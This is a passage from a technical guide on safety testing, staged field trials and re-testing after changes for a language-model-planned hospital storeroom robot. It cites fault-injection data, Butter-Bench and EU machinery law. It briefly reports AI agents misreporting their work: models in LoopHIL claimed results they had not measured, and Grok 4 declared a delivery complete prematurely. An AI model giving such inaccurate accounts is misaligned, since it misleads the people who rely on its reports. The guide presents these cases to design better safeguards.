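Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the average response took 35 to 40 milliseconds and the longest took 53 to 58, excluding braking. Huang and colleagues call the longest observed time a worst-case time, but in one scene the slowest image capture, detection and decision add up to 76 milliseconds. These didn't happen in the same cycle during the test, though nothing rules it out. A cautious engineer would use at least 76 milliseconds, which adds about 3 cm to the walking distance.

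The researchers also injected four faults:

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| One processor's regular "alive" signal stops | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
| The neural-network chip hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| The supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| A sensor fails | 2.01 s | 1.2 s |

The designers set the sensor threshold to 2 seconds to avoid false alarms, but a person can walk 3.2 m in that time. The second processor should keep protecting people unless a single cause affects both cameras, such as a power cut that darkens the room. This processor would also be the only protection during a 40-second restart, so a storeroom robot should probably stand still until both processors are working again.

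Conventional code applies the rule, but a neural network detects the people. If the network misses a porter, the code has no distance to check. In TR 5469's terms, the language model is a development aid, but the detector is part of the safety function, at usage level A1. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the detector misses people, or a PFHD. They describe the platform as a path towards PL d and don't claim certification.

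### How much published evidence exists

Very few hardware-in-the-loop tests of language-model planners appear to have been published. A limited search of preprints since June 2025 found no study that connected a live planner to real controllers and systematically injected faults like the seven above. The search didn't cover drones, and companies may have unpublished test results.

The closest study is the humanoid benchmark by Bajrami and colleagues, which is designed to apply the same rules to tests in text, in simulation and on hardware. The text results are complete and the simulation results are preliminary. The only hardware evidence so far is one trial in which the researchers disconnected the camera and the robot correctly did not move. Lima and colleagues encountered two real emergency stops, but they report no response times and tested their outdoor robot only in simulation. In *Architecting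 Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), the same planning software drove a simulated arm and a real one side by side, but this was also a demonstration without failure rates.

The term can also mislead someone searching for evidence. *LoopHIL* (2026) puts hardware in the loop for language-model agents, but those agents develop wireless devices and don't plan for robots. They completed 79% of their tasks with access to the hardware and its instruments, and 54% without it. Smaller models often reported results they hadn't measured, so if the storeroom developer has a language model write up her rig tests, she should check its report against the instrument logs.

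## Staged field trials and changes after approval

Tests in simulation and on the rig leave out the nurses and porters who will share the aisles with the storeroom robot. A staged field trial brings them in gradually and gives the robot more freedom at each stage. The developer writes down beforehand which results will let the robot advance and which will send it back. Otherwise, she would be tempted to explain away one bad result after a month of good ones.

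### Five stages for the storeroom robot

The thresholds below are illustrative. They assume that the protective stop already meets its performance level, because no trial stage is long enough to demonstrate that.

| Stage | What the developer measures | Condition for moving on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow: the planner receives real requests, but people fetch the items | Dangerous plans, and how many the plan check stops | 3,000 plans, with no dangerous one passing the check | A dangerous plan passes the check: correct the fault and restart the count |
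| Approval: a person approves each plan, and the robot carries it out in a closed-off aisle | Rejected plans, wrongly approved plans, failed skills | 500 approved plans, none dangerous | Someone approves a dangerous plan: return to shadow |
| Emptied room: the robot acts without approval, and a supervisor outside holds a stop button | Stopping distances, dropped items, drawers left open | 300 different staged scenes without a dangerous event | The robot hits a dummy or stops too late: return to the rig |
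| Supervised: the robot works among staff with a supervisor nearby | Interventions, near misses, dangerous plans | 600 hours across all shifts, with no injury and no dangerous plan passing the check | The robot touches someone, or the supervisor has to prevent harm: return to the emptied room |
| Limited unsupervised use: no supervisor, but a daily cap on plans | The same, plus reports from staff | 60,000 clean plans in total | A dangerous plan or serious near miss: return to supervised operation |

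Each threshold supports only a modest claim. Finding no dangerous plans among 3,000 shows with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000, or one dangerous plan every 50 hours. Completing the 300 staged scenes without a failure shows with the same confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but only for similar scenes.

The 500 approved plans take about 25 hours and establish only an upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of dangerous plans, or one every eight hours. A planner that produced one dangerous plan in 100 would almost certainly fail this test, but one that produced one in 1,000 would pass 61% of the time. The bound also applies to the planner and the reviewer together, so the developer has to count the rejected plans too. If the reviewer rejected five dangerous plans while approving 500 safe ones, the planner's own rate is about 1%, and this is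 the rate that matters once the robot no longer waits for approval.

In the shadow stage, the items that people fetched show where the stock database was wrong. But the robot doesn't carry out the planner's plans, so if a plan would have sent it to an empty shelf, the trial doesn't show what the planner would have done next. For a planner that issues one call at a time, the shadow stage tests only the first call.

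The last stage limits how many plans the robot carries out unsupervised while evidence accumulates. The developer could allow 100 plans a day in the first month and 200 in the second, then the full 480. Counting the 15,500 plans from the shadow, approval and supervised stages, the robot would reach 60,000 after about four and a half months of unsupervised use. Those 60,000 plans support the claim of one dangerous plan in 1,000 hours only if the planner hasn't changed and someone has read them all. Reading them would take about 167 hours at ten seconds a plan.

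In the EU, the legal work has to come before the supervised stage, because the Machinery Regulation requires the CE marking before a machine is first used "for its intended purpose". Trials in a closed aisle or an emptied room probably don't count as that, but fetching supplies for nurses does, even with a supervisor present. The later stages can therefore confirm the safety case but can't replace any part of it.

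### How driverless taxis expanded

Driverless taxi services have grown in similar stages, which California enforces. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles, and the company must also prepare a structured safety case.

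On its own, 50,000 miles is weak evidence of safety. The driverless taxi company Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes, or one every 263,000 miles. At that rate, an average driver has an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a driver who has five times as many still has a 39% chance. The mileage requirement can catch gross faults, but the safety case has to provide the evidence against less obvious ones.

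Waymo's record is much stronger evidence because of its size. The company reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. It did this analysis itself and benefits from the result, though it publishes the data and method. The miles span many software releases, so they are better evidence about how the company releases software than about any one version.

Waymo adds its own stages when it enters a new city. It first drives with a specialist in the car, then carries employees with nobody at the wheel, then invites people from an interest list, and finally opens the service to everyone. It opened the Houston service to everyone in August 2026, six months after the first invited riders. By then it had carried more than 100,000 of them. When Waymo adopted a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it put a specialist back in the car.

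*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo approves each release. Reviewers apply twelve criteria, among them predicted collisions, compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity and improper stops. The company sets its targets before each evaluation. Specialists report on each criterion, a steering committee makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board also decides how to deploy the release, including how fast to roll it out and how many miles to allow in each city. No single criterion automatically blocks a release, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't judge how strict the criteria are.

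Waymo predicts collision rates by combining real collisions with simulations of what could have happened in near collisions. This method would be particularly useful in the supervised stage, when supervisors prevent some injuries that the robot would otherwise cause, for example by stopping the storeroom robot before it sets a box on someone's foot. The accident record omits these injuries, so it can make the robot look safer than it is. The developer should therefore reconstruct each intervention and ask what would have happened without it.

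The comparison with driverless cars fails in several ways. Police, insurers and hospitals record crashes, which gives Waymo a human rate to compare against, but nobody records how often porters leave drawers open, so the hospital would have to measure that first. Exposure also differs enormously, since one storeroom produces about 175,000 plans a year. A driverless car's most serious mistakes usually end in a visible collision, while a wrong box may sit on a ward for days before anyone notices. Waymo develops its own driving software and can decide when to change it, but a developer who rents a language model can't decide when the model changes. No authority grants storeroom robots a permit for each stage, so the developer has to enforce her own conditions for moving to the next one, preferably by giving the decision to someone with no stake in the launch date.

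### Humanoids in factories

Ding and colleagues mention industrial pilot projects with humanoid robots from Agility, Figure and Apptronik. The companies have published more about output than about safety. Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. In the same month, Agility reported that its Digit robot had moved more than 100,000 containers in a warehouse in Georgia.

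These numbers show that the hardware can repeat one task for months. They don't cover how often the robots acted dangerously or how people nearby were protected. Even if all 1,250 of Figure's hours were free of dangerous events, they would only support a claim that such events happen at most once every 420 hours. The tasks also leave little for a language-model planner to decide, because the robot does nearly the same thing every time. A storeroom developer can learn more about planning from slower robots doing less predictable work.

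### Butter-Bench

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave language models control of a small wheeled robot in a real office. They chose a robot with no arm so that poor grasping couldn't hide poor planning. Each model could drive, rotate, wait, take photographs, read a map and exchange messages with people. It made five attempts at each of six tasks related to delivering butter. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

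| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short legs | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

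Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average success rate across all tasks at 40%, while people averaged 95%. Differences between models mean little with only five runs per task, because a model that failed all five could still have a true success rate of up to 45% on that task. But all six models failed to notice in every run that the recipient had moved, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The failed handovers are the most relevant to a storeroom. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and set off for its charger six seconds later. A storeroom robot that did this with its arm still extended could pull a box out of a nurse's hands. The developer shouldn't rely on the planner to wait. She can have the handover skill check a weight sensor and finish only when someone has taken the item.

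The robot also drove down stairs. When the researchers told the model that it was controlling a wheeled robot, it began to avoid stairs but had trouble recognising them. In one case the robot approached the stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove off the edge. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody can list every physical limit in a prompt. The storeroom developer doesn't have to list them all if the navigation software keeps the robot out of marked areas and a downward-facing sensor stops the wheels at an edge.

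The models date from 2025, and scores for newer ones don't seem to be public. The closest newer physical result comes from the GPT-6 Astra trials, in which the model controlled arm movements directly. Researchers halted those trials after the robots damaged equipment. Anthropic has also tested language models controlling robots, but it paused the simulator between calls to estimate the best the models could do. None of these tests measured the failure rate of a current planner restricted to a few ready-made skills, so the storeroom developer has to measure her own planner's rate.

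### Why human approval weakens

The approval stage depends on a person noticing a dangerous plan among many good ones, and people do this badly. In a laboratory experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Reading plans is a different task, and a nurse who knows the storeroom may do better than a volunteer. However, the storeroom planner should produce far fewer than one dangerous plan in 100, and that rarity would make reviewers more likely to miss one. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 500 plans, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous plans is 0.6% if they miss none, about 0.85% if they miss 30% of dangerous plans, and about 6% if they miss 90%.

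The developer can measure reviewers' miss rate by planting dangerous plans among the real ones. The software must block the planted plans even if a reviewer approves them. With one planted plan in every 50, a reviewer working at the normal pace would see one about every two and a half hours. If reviewers caught all 59 of 59 planted plans, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of plans like those. Testing them on 59 planted plans would take about 148 hours, much longer than the approval stage, so the developer would have to extend that stage or accept a weaker claim.

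Planted plans also keep reviewers alert by making dangerous plans less rare, so the measured rate holds only while the planting continues. The software should also record how long each approval takes. If the typical time falls from 12 seconds to 2, the reviewers have probably stopped reading the plans.

Human approval of plans shouldn't become a permanent safeguard, even with good reviewers. Under the Machinery Regulation, designers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and a work rate set by the machine. A nurse who has to approve a plan every three minutes faces both. Approval makes sense temporarily, while the developer collects evidence, or later for a few unusual plans that the software can identify.

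### What a change does to the evidence

Evidence from a field trial applies to the version and location that the developer tested. Some changes affect nearly all of that evidence, and others affect very little of it.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | Where testing should restart |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Rate of dangerous plans, response times, calibration for asking questions | Replay of old requests, rig timing tests, then shadow |
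| Edited prompt | Rate of dangerous plans, even for requests the edit doesn't mention | Replay, then shadow |
| New skill | Hazard analysis, plan-check rules | Hazard analysis, rig, then emptied room |
| New site | Map, usual requests, sight lines, floor grip | Shadow at the new site, then emptied room |
| Heavier load or longer arm | Stopping distance, force limits | Safety calculation, rig, then emptied room |
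| Security patch | Timing, and possibly plans that depend on rounding | Rig timing tests and replay |

The PFHD of the protective stop survives a new model or prompt as long as the safety hardware and its settings stay the same.

A good record in one hospital may not carry over to the next. In a 2026 review of robotics, the research institute Epoch AI concludes that robots have rarely demonstrated transfer to new objects, places and tasks, and that nobody should assume it without a demonstration. Most demonstrations it reviewed showed robots tuned for particular tasks in particular settings. A planner that selects ready-made skills may transfer better than a learned arm movement, but a second hospital will still have different abbreviations, shelf labels and blind corners.

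California treats a new area or a new vehicle as a reason for a fresh review. A company must file an updated passenger safety plan when a change would materially affect its existing one, according to the rule Waymo quotes in an earlier filing. In January 2026, Waymo asked to cover more of the state and use another vehicle. The state's utilities commission, CPUC (2026), wanted more information about unaccompanied minors and about rider safety when operations are disrupted. It approved the request in August, more than six months after Waymo applied, although Waymo had driven hundreds of millions of miles by then.

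### Substantial modification

European machinery law has its own test for changes. Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

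Suppose the hospital fits a longer arm that reaches beyond the area the scanner covers. The robot then needs a second scanner, and connecting it means reprogramming the safety controller. If the manufacturer didn't plan for this change, it is a substantial modification, and the hospital legally becomes the manufacturer. The hospital then has to assess the robot and declare, on its sole responsibility, that the robot complies.

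In *Machinery regulation gets an update*, Hugheston-Roberts (2024), head of machinery safety at the testing company TÜV SÜD, welcomes the definition because the old directive left owners to decide when a change was substantial. He also says that if a modification has increased the risk, only the modification needs assessment. The regulation's text seems to require more. It limits the duty to the affected machine when several machines form an assembly, but otherwise refers to the whole machine.

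Replacing the language model would often not count as a substantial modification. Suppose the hospital replaces the model without asking the manufacturer, and the risk increases because the robot starts leaving more drawers open. If a new rule in the plan check solves the problem, the robot needs no new guard or change to its safety control system, so the third condition isn't met. The same would probably be true if the new model confused two kinds of syringe. A developer who re-tested only after substantial modifications would miss some of the most dangerous changes.

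The rule is stricter for importers and distributors. Either one counts as the manufacturer if it changes a product in a way that might affect compliance. A distributor that rewrites the prompt for each hospital could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties more easily than a hospital that rewrites its own.

The manufacturer can plan for model updates in the original risk assessment, stating which changes it expects and which tests each must pass. An update within those limits is foreseen, so it isn't a substantial modification. The manufacturer still has to make sure that the updated robot is safe.

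### The short life of hosted models

A developer who rents a model may have to replace it because the supplier retires it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025 and ended developers' access that July. This was unusually quick, but suppliers often retire models after a year or two. Anthropic's policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice.

The five stages would take nearly six months, so a planner built on GPT-4.5 would have lost access to the model before the trial ended. With 60 days' notice, the developer has time for a replay, a new shadow stage and a month of supervised operation, but not for 3,000 hours with the replacement model. She should choose a model whose published end date falls after the trial, or run a local copy.

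A local copy doesn't end all changes, because the computer it runs on still needs security patches. Van der Zwaan, an executive at Solid Sands, argues that the new machinery law ends the practice of qualifying software once and then freezing it. His company sells test suites for software tools, and his claim goes further than the wording of the law. But he is right that a manufacturer can't leave known security holes open for years to preserve old test results, so re-testing has to be cheap enough to do regularly.

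### A re-test plan

Much of the work of re-testing is having people judge plans, and the developer can reuse most of their earlier judgments. Suppose she has 60,000 logged requests with the original scene descriptions, and people have already judged the plan for each one. She runs the new planner on all of them. If it gives exactly the same skill calls for 58,000, those plans are as safe as before. People only need to judge the other 2,000, which takes about six hours at ten seconds each.

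If none of the 2,000 is dangerous, the new planner has 60,000 clean plans for the same mix of requests. That is as much evidence about plans as the old one had, but it doesn't show how the new planner would react after a skill fails, because the old recordings don't change in response to what it does. The shadow and supervised stages have to test that, though they can be shorter than the first time.

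A re-test plan should contain:

- the exact versions of the model, prompt, decoder settings, plan check and skills, so that everyone knows what the result applies to;
- the logged requests, plus scenarios that the developer has never used for correcting the prompt;
- every plan that was dangerous in the past, with several new wordings of the request that produced it;
- a table like the one above, showing where testing restarts after each kind of change;
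- pass limits set before the test, and the name of the person who decides;
- a way back to the old version, which for a hosted model exists only until the supplier retires it.

If the hospital has several robots, the new version should start on one of them while the others keep the old version. Any difference between the robots in the same week is then less likely to come from a change in the requests.

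### Logs and near misses

These comparisons depend on good logs. For each request, the developer should keep the full prompt with its scene description, the model's reply, all version numbers, the plan check's decision, the result of each skill, and any protective stop or human intervention. The developer also needs to protect staff names and any footage that identifies a patient.

The California DMV requires driverless cars to carry a recorder that stores the state of the sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. That would be too short for a planner, because a drawer left open may trip someone 20 minutes after the robot drove away, and the planning mistake happened even earlier. The storeroom log has to go back at least to the original request. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety-software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. A planner outside the safety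 functions may not fall under this rule, but it would be sensible to keep its versions for as long.

Near misses are events that could have hurt someone but didn't, such as a porter stepping over an open drawer. They are useful because they happen much more often than injuries. Suppose the robot normally makes two protective stops an hour and a new model doubles this. After one day, the log would contain about 96 stops instead of 48, far more than chance would explain. If the robot normally produced one dangerous plan in 1,000 hours, a doubling of that rate would take months to detect. The developer can use the extra stops to decide what to investigate, though they don't prove that anyone was in danger. The California DMV similarly requires driverless-car companies to report hard braking, system failures and vehicles that get stuck.

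Logs miss events that no sensor detects, so staff need an easy way to report them. A nurse could press a button on the robot in two seconds to save the last hour of records, whereas a form that takes ten minutes would usually be left blank. If reports suddenly stop, staff may have given up reporting. The reports could also influence the law, because the European Commission has to consider known accidents and serious "close calls" when it decides which kinds of machine belong on the list that can require outside assessment.

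### Withdrawing approval

Some events should stop the robot immediately, however good its record has been. They include an injury, a protective stop that fails or comes too late, and the discovery that the model or prompt changed without a re-test.

A single dangerous plan is harder to interpret. If the true rate is one in 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one in the first 200 hours is still 18%, while the chance of two or more is below 2%. After the first dangerous plan, the developer could return to supervised operation while she looks for the cause. After a second within 200 hours, she should withdraw the claim and the approval that depends on it.

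Withdrawal can be partial. California's new rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather. The hospital could likewise remove one skill, close one aisle to the robot or limit it to the day shift. This is reasonable when the cause of a dangerous plan is known and the restriction removes that cause. If the cause is unknown, nobody can tell which restriction would help.

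The hospital must also be able to manage without the robot. If it has cut the porters' hours because the robot fetches most supplies, stopping the robot will delay deliveries to the wards, so managers will hesitate to stop it. The safety case should therefore name enough people to take over on every shift, and the trial should include at least one unannounced day when they have to.
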